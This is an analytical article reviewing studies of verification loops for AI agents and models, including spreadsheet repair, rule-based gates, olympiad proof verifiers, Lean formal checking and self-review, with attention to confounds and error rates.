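Sigurðarson ran one agent five times on the same 100 tasks, and 12 tasks passed in some runs and failed in others, even with the model set to pick its most likely output at every step. Of the 11 failures that GPT for Work considered genuine, 7 passed in at least half of the repeat runs. Dastidar treats differences below about three points as unresolved, and the loop's 1.5-point difference is well below that.

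A count of repairs is less affected by this noise than a difference between two scores, because each repair is a workbook that was wrong before the loop acted on it and right afterwards. The count would still vary from run to run. Six repairs in 400 tasks are compatible with a long-run average of about 2 to 13 per 400 tasks, or 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

This matters most for the study's boldest claim, that a loop works only if the model checking the work is not the one that wrote it. Leni replaced Leni-Cell-S with Opus, the model that had written the workbooks, and rescues fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes the drop to a model's tendency to rationalise cells it has just written when asked to verify them. That may be right, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time even if the two verifiers were equally good.

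Opus had written the workbooks and had no special training in checking them, so the swap also changed two things at once. Dastidar points out that the missing test would use a large model from another provider that did not write the workbook.

There is some reason to think that training matters. SpreadsheetBench 2 is a harder successor to SpreadsheetBench, with business workbooks that average about twelve sheets. Ma and colleagues list Opus 4.6 as the best model on it in March 2026, and it solved only 12% of the debugging tasks. In those tasks, a model must find and correct errors in an existing workbook, so bias towards its own work can't explain the low score. However, the tasks are much larger than Leni's, and one missed cell fails the whole task.

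### Two benchmarks with nothing to recalculate

Leni also tested its product on BullshitBench, a set of 100 professional-sounding questions about invented concepts. An answer passes if it rejects the invented concept. Recalculation can't detect a false premise, so a small trained model splits each question into claims and marks those it classifies as fabricated. Correct rejections rose from 87% to 97% with Opus 4.6 and from 91% to 98% with Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model.

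These figures compare the whole procedure with a single model call, so they don't isolate the effect of the checking step. A system that rejected every question would also get a perfect score, so Dastidar tested the procedure on 100 difficult but legitimate questions. It refused none of them, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 3.6% for questions of that kind. Those questions weren't written to resemble the fabricated ones, so the rate for legitimate questions that sound made up is unknown.

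Dastidar predicted that checks are worth more on longer chains. GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require long sequences of tool use, should have tested this. Leni scored 75.2%, against an internal estimate of about 60% for the bare model with simple tools. Planning and choosing a suitable model for each step account for nearly all of the gain. The loop adds about one point, or fewer than two questions, to the estimated score without it. An earlier company report gave Leni 77.6%, partly because it counted the best of several attempts. Dastidar found the mistake by regrading every stored run, and the correction removed the apparent evidence for the prediction.

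### Rules that check plans and answers

A rule written in ordinary code takes even less compute. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) adds such rules, called gates, to a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it ends the run itself. Eleven gates check the agent's plan, for instance whether each tool exists and whether a step refers to a result that no earlier step produces. Seven more check an answer, rejecting it if it is empty, is a tool's error message, or gives a date where a person is needed.

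The pilot used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, and five questions that each require four linked facts from a set of twenty paragraphs.

| Configuration | Runs | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Plain agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gates, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Gates, a planner and model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 |

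The jump from zero to eight looks enormous, but there are two problems with it. Afoud and Wu report that the second pass over the questions reproduced the first exactly, so eight of ten runs amount to four of five questions. (The single success with gates and a planner is hard to square with this, since identical passes would give an even number.)

The larger problem is that the agents with gates also had loop controls, one of which blocks repeated identical tool calls. When Afoud and Wu removed the step limit, the agents without gates called the same tool over and over until the provider cut them off. That control alone could have prevented this. Afoud and Wu acknowledge the confound and plan to separate the effects of gates and loop controls.

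Across the logged runs, the gates rejected 24 outputs, and in eight cases the retry gave a different answer that passed. Afoud and Wu count these as corrections, although a different answer that passes the gates can still be wrong. The gates need no model calls, but retries do. Even so, the agent with gates and no planner averaged 11.8 calls per run, compared with 12 for the plain agent, which used its full allowance every time.

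The gates missed errors of meaning. One question identifies a continent through the birthplace of Ignacio Esparza, then asks for the son of the navigator who explored that continent's east coast for England. The agent correctly found that Esparza came from Guadalajara, but it then named the wrong navigator and from that result arrived at James Cook. Every gate passed both names because they were real, of the right type and present in the retrieved text. In another run, all seven answer gates accepted a placeholder of three dots. A model judge caught it, and Afoud and Wu then wrote a rule for it in three lines of code.

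That catch was a rare success for the judges, which ran on the same small model as the agent. The plan judge rejected all five plans it was given, usually because they did not guarantee what a search would find, which no plan can do. The rejections happened to help, because the system then worked without a plan, and planning had made results worse.

### What a rule can decide

Gates do better when the task has explicit rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four gates on a simulated airline's customer service, where the booking software carries out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures of GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive model, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The gates compare each requested change with the stored booking and block any that breaks a rule.

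The smaller model's share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain, though on the same 50 tasks. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and the interval around the gain almost reaches zero. Nearly all of the smaller model's gain came from one gate that blocks forbidden cancellations, which fired 161 times and was correct each time. Deterministic rules can be inaccurate, though, and only 5% of another gate's alarms were correct.

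The cancellation gate works because the database records the fare, the insurance and the flown segments, which together determine whether a passenger may cancel. A rule can similarly check whether a formula evaluates or a cited document exists. But it can check whether the formula is the one the user needed, or whether the document supports the claim, only if someone can specify the criteria in advance.

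A study of medical records shows how much this kind of check can miss. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), six agents wrote up 48 synthetic cases, most of which also came in a version with a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. Without checks on content, 19.4% of runs put a serious error into the record. Adding eleven rules, such as one requiring that a cited source exist and be current, lowered this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Also adding a language model that compared each entry with the sources lowered it to 13.2%.

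In the misleading versions, the agents opened the altered document in 83% of runs, counting those with and without errors, and 58% of the false statements cited it. In those cases the agents had found the document but misjudged it, and a rule that looks for a valid citation will pass such a statement. The drawback of the extra protection was that about two thirds of the blocked entries would have done no harm. However, the agents could revise a blocked entry, and Eminovic and colleagues detected no fall in the share of tasks completed correctly.

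Rules and model judges also tend to miss different things. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared their verdicts on 1,119 labelled agent actions and found that they failed almost independently. The result was less clear on an outside collection, where both missed most cases. The failures of paired model judges overlapped more. Adding more rules cut the rules' own misses by 20%, but the rules and judge together caught no more than before.

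## Olympiad proofs written with and without a verifier

Proofs written in ordinary language can't be checked by recalculating cells or comparing them with a booking record, so systems that write such proofs mostly rely on language models as verifiers. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, is good for measuring how much these verifiers help. It sets six new problems each year, and graders mark each proof out of 7, for a maximum of 42 points.

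### The 2025 loop

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built an early verifier loop for olympiad proofs out of prompts alone. One model plays every role, without tools or web search:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
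3. Under a different prompt, it goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a step may be true but the reasoning for it is incomplete.
4. Optionally, it reviews the report and deletes false alarms.
5. It corrects the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times out of five, and gives up if serious problems keep appearing.

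The loop solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang put its accuracy at about 85.7%, or 36 of 42 points, which presumably includes one point for the unsolved problem. Their baseline comes from *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released competitions. The same models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% there, respectively.

Huang and Yang write that the gain "isolates the contribution of our pipeline", which is fair for the pipeline as a whole but doesn't isolate the verifier's contribution. Gemini 2.5 Pro can think for at most 32,768 tokens in one call, and it almost always ran out while writing its first solution. Step 2 gives it a second allowance, and Huang and Yang saw the solutions improve noticeably there, before the verifier was used. Every later correction adds another allowance. The baseline's attempts also add up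 to a lot of reasoning, but each starts from scratch, so none can build on another.

For each problem, the baseline model wrote 32 solutions and chose the most promising one for human graders, so it wasn't a single pass either. One unselected attempt would probably have scored lower. The comparison may therefore understate what a true single-pass pipeline loses, although it overstates how much the verifier contributes.

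The evidence for the two scores also differs. Human judges graded the baseline, while Huang and Yang offer the printed proofs as their main evidence. They reran the loop until it produced a solution. They initially gave Gemini hints on two problems, which it later solved without hints, but less efficiently.

Results from a second contest resolve some of these doubts. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code's release. The loop scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants, and the model alone scored 57.7%. This comparison still doesn't separate the effect of verification from the effect of the extra reasoning.

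Huang and Yang did not measure how often their verifier is wrong. They observed that it seldom misses a critical error and expected repeated runs to catch the rest, but the same model reading the same proof is likely to miss the same errors again. Requiring a proof to pass five runs also rejects more correct proofs. If each run independently raised a false alarm on 10% of correct proofs, only 59% of correct proofs would pass all five.

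### The 2026 Nemotron system

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures the errors of the verifier in a larger system that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 olympiad. The system uses three versions of the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. GA is the general release, SFT had further training on worked examples of proofs and reviews, and RL had reinforcement learning on proof problems. None has tools, internet access or a formal proof checker.

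For each problem, the system starts with 384 proofs. Each version writes 16 proofs for each of eight prompts, which suggest different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or searching for counterexamples. SFT and RL then each judge every proof eight times. They score a proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal error. The panel accepts a proof only if all 16 scores are 1.

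If the panel accepts none of the proofs, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked ones and attaches up to eight critiques to each. Each of the three versions then writes four revisions of each proof, producing up to 192 new proofs for the panel to judge. The search runs for at most eight rounds. All three versions then score the finalists on the olympiad's 0-to-7 scale, with 48 judgments per proof, and the system submits the proof with the highest average score.

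Official graders gave the system 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Four of its proofs earned full marks, and those for Problems 3 and 6 got one point each. Three of the four full-mark proofs came from the first round, so sampling and selection alone would have found them. The fourth, for Problem 2, needed a revision.

### Round 1 against round 8

Moshkov and colleagues tested the system on 30 other problems, most of them hard, worth 210 points in total. A jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) scored the proofs. When one version worked alone, it wrote 128 proofs in the first round and judged them itself.

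| System | Points from accepted proofs, round 1 | Points from accepted proofs, round 8 | Round 8, plus the best proof where none was accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 34 (5 problems) | 145 (23) | 162 |
| RL | 47 (7) | 152 (23) | 180 |
| SFT | 70 (10) | 147 (21) | 165 |
| All three | 91 (13) | 167 (25) | 188 |

By these figures, the later rounds add 76 points for the full system. Most of that gain comes from the scoring method, which gives a problem zero until the verifier accepts a proof of it, even if the pool already contains a good one.

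A separate experiment scored the top-ranked proof for every problem after the first round, whether or not the verifier had accepted it. The pool of 384 proofs earned 158 points this way. The comparable final score is 188, so the later rounds added about 30 points to what the system would actually have submitted. (The comparison is approximate, because RL alone ranked the proofs in that experiment.)

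Even the 158 points are far from a single-pass result, since they come from the best of 384 proofs, each judged eight times. None of these figures is the score of one proof drawn at random, so we can't tell from them how much a pipeline would lose by writing one proof and submitting it.

The system probably could not have earned the 30 points by writing more first drafts with the same model. Doubling RL's first-round proofs from 128 to 256 raised the score of the top-ranked proofs from 135 to 139. Adding 64 proofs from SFT instead, which took about the same number of tokens, raised it to 159, because SFT could solve problems that RL could not.

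### The price of a unanimous vote

To test the verifier separately, Moshkov and colleagues took 300 proofs from the full system's run, including all 25 that the panel had accepted. They counted a proof as correct if the jury gave it 7 points. The published percentages imply about 123 correct proofs and 177 wrong ones, and the counts in the last column are calculated from those totals.

| Judges | Votes required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Correct among accepted |
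|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 95 of 151 |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 44 of 66 |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 38 of 46 |
| RL and SFT | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 23 of 25 |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 50 of 80 |
| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 85 of 130 |

Allowing two dissenting votes admits 27 more correct proofs and 28 more wrong ones. The sample contains an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates are useful for comparing the rules but don't describe the whole pool. The rates are also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6.5% to 27.9% for the false-accept rate under the 14-vote rule.

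RL and SFT work well together because they miss different errors. SFT alone accepted eight wrong proofs. RL's votes removed six of them, and GA's would have removed only two. This is a smaller version of the benefit that Lu and colleagues found in verifiers from a different model family.

The false-alarm rate of 81.3% does little damage here, though it would ruin most of the pipelines described so far, because a rejected proof stays in the pool. It usually ranks high enough for revision, and the system can still submit it if the panel accepts nothing. In the break-even formula, $f$ is very high but $b$ is close to zero, since a failed revision doesn't overwrite the original. The last column of the round-by-round table shows the value of keeping rejected proofs. On the five problems where the panel accepted nothing, the full system's best remaining proofs earned 21 points.

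A false accept is harder to undo. Once a version has an accepted proof, it stops writing proofs, and the whole search ends after that round. The final selection can choose another finalist if there is one, but it can't write a new proof.

Suppose a pool holds 10 correct proofs and 30 persuasive wrong ones, and the panel's verdicts on them are independent. If acceptance requires all 16 votes, the panel has an 87% chance of accepting at least one correct proof, even though it rejects four out of five correct proofs. It has a 28% chance of accepting at least one wrong proof. Requiring only 14 votes raises both chances above 99%, a much larger increase for wrong proofs. If the strict panel accepts nothing, the search goes to another round.

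The strict rule does more harm if the system discards rejected proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tried a shortcut that judged each first-round proof three times instead of up to 64 and forwarded only the best 32. They replayed it on problems where the standard system had needed at least one revision, and in 44% of them it discarded the draft that later became the accepted proof. Human reviewers graded those accepted proofs and found 13 of 14 fully correct.

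### Wrong proofs that every judge passed

The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 accepted proofs. Another lost one point over a formality, and the last scored zero because it wrongly treated the columns of an arrangement as interchangeable. An explicit counterexample disproves the optimum it claims. All 16 votes on that proof were favourable, as were eight more that Moshkov and colleagues later collected from GA. No voting rule could therefore have rejected it without also rejecting correct proofs.

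The jury also consists of language models, so the 1.1% excludes errors that both the panel and the jury miss. The olympiad's official marks give some idea of how often this happens. At the end of the contest, the panel and the jury each gave the system a total of roughly 32 points, and the official total was 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the models gave about four points across the two problems and the official graders gave two.

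The panel gave both proofs too much partial credit rather than falsely accepting them. The search on both problems continued until the deadline, which suggests that the panel never accepted either proof outright. But judge models from four companies overrated the same two proofs, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a blind spot the models share. The true false-accept rate is therefore probably above 1.1%, though two problems are too few to show by how much.

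A program can catch some of these errors. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield et al., 2026) describes a loop that searches small and degenerate cases for counterexamples to each bound claimed in a proof, and recomputes algebra with a symbolic package. That search might have exposed the false optimum. But finding no counterexample doesn't prove that a bound holds, so the search can refute a step but can't confirm the whole proof.

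### Stronger models leave less to repair

Hasan and colleagues ran their loop on the 2026 olympiad and compared it with each model provider's coding agent. A different model from the one that wrote the proof audited each run, and three former olympiad medallists reviewed the audits.

| Model | Provider's agent | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
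| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |

The weakest model gained the most and the strongest had nothing to gain. The loop also had limits for weaker models, since none of the last three solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs. Hasan and colleagues don't attribute the gains to verification, because the two set-ups also differ in running time, tools, retrieval and the number of agents.

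In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for a loop in which a separate reviewer sends a worker's proof back for revision. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems with or without the loop. With the loop, Kimi K3 went from four solved problems to six and GLM-5.3 from two to four, while DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at four.

By July 2026, a single call could be enough to write a correct olympiad proof. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four proofs of each of the six 2026 problems, with no tools and no loop. One proof ran past the output limit and needed a new attempt with less thinking. Three model judges, working from marking rubrics, passed all 24. Human experts then marked one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. Only model judges checked the other 18, but the six human marks are enough to show that a single-pass pipeline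 with this model can reach a perfect score. With $p$ so close to 1, the main risk becomes a verifier rejecting correct proofs.

A review loop can still help with harder mathematics. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 for 150 hours on 100 problems from Lean-Eval, a benchmark of research-level proofs. The ordinary agent solved 34 problems in about 30 hours and then made no further progress, while the agent with a reviewer solved 63. More running time therefore can't explain the whole gain, although the agent with the reviewer also had a library of lemmas proved in earlier runs.

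### What a proof checker guarantees

The Lean-Eval proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules, regardless of how convincing the argument is. It would therefore reject the persuasive but invalid step that Nemotron accepted in 24 judgments. Its false-accept rate for invalid steps is zero unless it has a bug.

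A formal proof has to be complete in every detail, which is very hard to achieve without feedback. On 50 problems from a university-level competition, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol produced 3 valid Lean proofs in direct calls, 46 as an agent with tools and 50 with the full loop. Kimi K3 produced 1, 4 and 47 in the same three setups. The results are provisional, and the setups differ in more than access to Lean, but GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 46 to 3 is one of the largest between an agent with feedback and a single call in the cases so far.

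A file that compiles may not prove the right theorem. It might rely on an extra axiom that assumes what the file should prove, or it might prove an easier statement. Zhang and colleagues therefore use Comparator, which checks whether the submitted theorem matches a trusted statement, restricts the permitted axioms and then runs the kernel.

That leaves the trusted statement as the remaining risk. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $2 - 3$ equals 0. Someone who overlooks this can write a theorem that looks like the original problem but means something else, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Comparator can't show that the trusted statement translates the informal problem correctly.

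A person or a model has to check the translation. On the public Lean leaderboard, new problems are reviewed before they are added, and only solutions are checked automatically. *Magenta* (2026), a system that writes its own Lean statements, adds a model judge after Lean has accepted the proof. The judge compares the original problem and informal reasoning with the Lean version and marks the solution incomplete if they differ in substance. This reintroduces a verifier that can accept wrong solutions, but it has less to check when the statement is short and the proof is long.

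OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows why the exact statement matters. It proves that a fluid that starts smooth and at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company released the proof in late 2026 with a public Lean version, which GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to write and verify.

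A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the theorem has to include an external force. The method, which Scientific American traces to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, is called forcing. The official Millennium Prize problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them would resolve it. OpenAI proved C and D, the two that allow an external force. The proof does not settle whether a fluid can break down in the same way without one. Anyone can run Lean to confirm that the proof establishes the theorem in the file, but they have to read the theorem to see which of these questions it answers.

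## Models asked to review their own answers

Most questions people ask a language model come with no proof checker, test suite or formula to check the answer against. The cheapest check left is self-review, in which the model rereads its answer and revises it with no new information. This takes only another prompt to the same model, so nobody has to write tests, label training data or pay for a second model. Each review still adds to the running cost, because a critique and a revision turn one call into three.

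### Early gains that depended on the right answer

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of self-review. A model writes an answer, comments on it under a second prompt and rewrites it under a third, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 points on average. Several of the tasks, such as making code more readable or writing a more engaging reply, had no single right answer, and people or GPT-4 judged which version was better.

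When models reviewed their own answers to maths problems, their scores rose by between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although a quarter of its answers were wrong, so at least three quarters of the wrong answers must have passed its review. When an external source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above five points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-review on reasoning tasks and found that it made models less accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

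Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same benchmarks because their experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The loop ended once the model's answer was right, so a revision could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But each question has five options, so a model that is told its answer is wrong and guesses among the other four, up to twice, finds the right one half the time. Such guessing would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% without any review.

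Huang and colleagues also found that some gains from self-review were due to a poor first prompt. One of the *Self-Refine* tasks was to write text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them. Self-review raised coverage from 44% to 67% by identifying missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, a single call covered 82% of the concepts, and self-review lowered this to 75%.

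Even a real gain from self-review should be weighed against other uses of the extra calls. In the same paper, GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose almost six points when it answered each question three times and the final answer was chosen by majority vote. Using three calls for an answer, a critique and a revision lowered its score by about one point.

### Finding an error and fixing it

One explanation is that models can fix errors but can't find them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected step-by-step solutions to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of five models, located it (or correctly reported that there was none) in only 52.9% of solutions. When given the location, a model corrected many wrong answers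 and spoiled few right ones. However, telling a model where its mistake is also tells it that it made one, which is much of what models learned from the correct answers in the earlier experiments.

Models that are good at recognising their errors aren't always good at repairing them, and the reverse is also true. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on their own wrong answers to 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% of its errors but repaired 29% when asked to verify and correct the solution. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and repaired 27%. A model can repair an error without noticing it because the revision prompt makes it work through the problem again. The recovery rate for self-review therefore has to be measured directly, since multiplying the catch rate by a fix rate would miss these repairs.

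Li's third model, DeepSeek-Chat, got 94% of the problems right and corrected 16.7% of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make deeper mistakes, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to correct than arithmetic slips. That may be true, but the 16.7% figure comes from 5 corrections in 30 errors, with a 95% interval of 6% to 35%. Li tested correction only on wrong answers, so we don't know how many right answers the models would have spoiled. At these rates, DeepSeek-Chat would lose accuracy overall if it changed more than about 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

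### Two studies from 2026

Zhang asked 29 open-weight models to revise their answers on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations). Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

Twelve of the 20 declines on BoolQ were smaller than one point, so for many models the second call mostly wasted money. But the largest gain was only 1.7 points, and some losses were severe. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3%, a net loss of 278 correct answers out of 3,270 questions. Devstral 2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Either it reversed most of its answers or it often failed to use the required format, which Zhang counts as a wrong answer.

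The wording of the request matters too. Zhang tested 11 models on BoolQ with five instructions, ranging from strong pressure to keep the answer to strong pressure to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Stronger pressure to change an answer added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier example of a model with low initial accuracy, gained the most on GSM8K. Revision corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%.

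That starting score is suspiciously low. GPT-3.5 got 75.9% on the same test in 2023, and in Zhang's study even the much larger Qwen2.5-72B started at only 41%. Models usually need room to write out their working on such problems, and Zhang documents a limit of 256 tokens in one GSM8K run, which can cut a solution short. If something similar held down Llama's first answers, much of the 25.5-point gain may have come from the second call giving the model a better chance to solve the problem, which is the same effect as correcting a poor first prompt.

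Zhang's study is also limited because it includes no commercial frontier models and its settings differ in prompts, token limits and the rules for accepting a revision. Zhang could recompute the before-and-after scores from individual answers in only two of the 82 settings. In one of them, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after review. The unchanged total is weak evidence that the model was careful about revising, because in 432 cases the program kept the original answer by default, without an explicit decision from the model.

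Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found more favourable results with five models, including commercial ones. Pooled across the models, self-review raised scores on every benchmark, including reasoning problems, expert-level exam questions and word games. Of the 35 pairs of model and benchmark, 19 showed a statistically significant gain and 4 showed a decline.

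The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that make every clause of a logical formula true. Finding these values can be very hard, but testing a proposed solution only requires checking each clause. Self-review removed about 66% of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, with no right answers changed to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97% to 100%.

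Some of this gain may also come from the prompts. In the review prompt, Stav and colleagues told the model to check each clause, while in the first prompt they only explained what makes a clause true. They made sure the review added no new facts about the task, but they did not test a first prompt that included the instruction to check each clause.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in their tasks, their models and how often the first answers were right. These results show how much each difference matters. The repaired and broken shares are calculated from the published figures. BBEH is BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the set of reasoning problems that Stav and colleagues used.

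| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open questions | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% |
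| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 88.2% |

In the first row, the score rose largely because the model had few correct answers to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 22 of 200 exam questions correctly, then broke 17 of those answers and repaired 22 others, ending with 27 correct. Even if it had broken all 22 correct answers, the 22 repairs would have kept its score from falling. With the same rates of breaking and repairing answers and a starting accuracy of 50%, it would have ended at 18%.

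The effect of self-review depends on the task, even for the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its correct answers to wrong ones on SAT puzzles, but it did so for most of them on the exam. A model can check a SAT solution clause by clause, whereas checking an exam answer requires the same expert knowledge as producing it. BoolQ is closer to the exam in this respect, because checking an answer mostly means rereading the passage.

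Stav and colleagues found the same tendency among the 23 kinds of problem in BBEH. They had two language models score how easy each kind was to verify, and this score had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from self-review. Self-review lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on film recommendations and raised it by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic-grid puzzles, which scored only 36 out of 100 for verifiability, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain the gains. These puzzles scored 97 for the amount of reasoning they need, and a second attempt at a long deduction can help even when there is no quick way to check the answer.

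A strong model can still benefit from reviewing its answers if it rarely changes the right ones. Gemini 3 Pro corrected only 9% of its errors on the open BBEH questions, but it changed so few right answers to wrong ones that its accuracy rose 1.4 points from 81%. Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier example of the break-even condition, corrected a much larger share of its errors on BoolQ but lost accuracy.

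### Rejecting an answer instead of revising it

A self-review can also end in a simple verdict. If the model rejects its answer, it starts again from scratch, and the process stops when it accepts one. A false alarm then costs another attempt but doesn't force a change to a right answer. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of this procedure with a quantity they call verifier gain:

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}$$

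Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. To see why it appears here, suppose the solver answers a problem correctly with probability $p$, and the verifier has catch rate $c$ and false-alarm rate $f$. An attempt produces a right answer that the verifier accepts with probability $A = p(1-f)$, and a wrong answer that it accepts with probability $W = (1-p)(1-c)$. In all other cases, the solver tries again with the same chances. The probability of ending with a right answer is therefore

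$$A + A(1-A-W) + A(1-A-W)^2 + \dots = \frac{A}{A+W}$$

which is the verifier's precision. With $p = 0.5$, $f = 0.1$ and $c = 0.6$, it is 69%, a gain of 19 points. If the verifier catches only 20% of wrong answers, precision falls to 53% and the gain to 3 points.

The formula is exact for one problem but can overestimate the gain on a mixed set. Suppose the solver always gets one problem right and essentially never gets another right. The verifier with $c = 0.6$ again has a precision of 69% across the two, because it accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones. But resampling still ends with one right answer and one wrong one, since the solver retries the hard problem until the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues therefore treat verifier gain as an upper bound. It did predict which pairs of solver and verifier gained most in real resampling, and the prediction improved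 as the limit rose from three attempts to ten.

Self-checking gained less than checking by another model of the same family, and both gained less than the cross-family checks described earlier. Part of this difference arises because a model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points from checking itself, but can add much more to a weaker model's work. That doesn't explain why models that were better at solving problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from another family.

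Stronger models may also have done much of the checking already. Lu and colleagues found self-checking phrases in nearly all of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases are weak evidence that a model actually checked its answer, but the pattern is consistent with the small gains that Qwen3 and DeepSeek made from a separate check. Sudoku, SAT and maths problems gained more than factual questions, which is similar to what Stav and colleagues found.

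### Do models favour their own reasoning?

Lu and colleagues attribute the weakness of self-checking partly to a bias towards solutions that resemble the verifier's own. *Verification Mirage* tests this with six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each model was as a verifier and how convincing its errors were.

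A model can approve its own wrong answer without being biased toward its own work. In the same experiments, when models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases. A model that misreads a scan once is likely to misread it again, and if it does, its old answer will look right.

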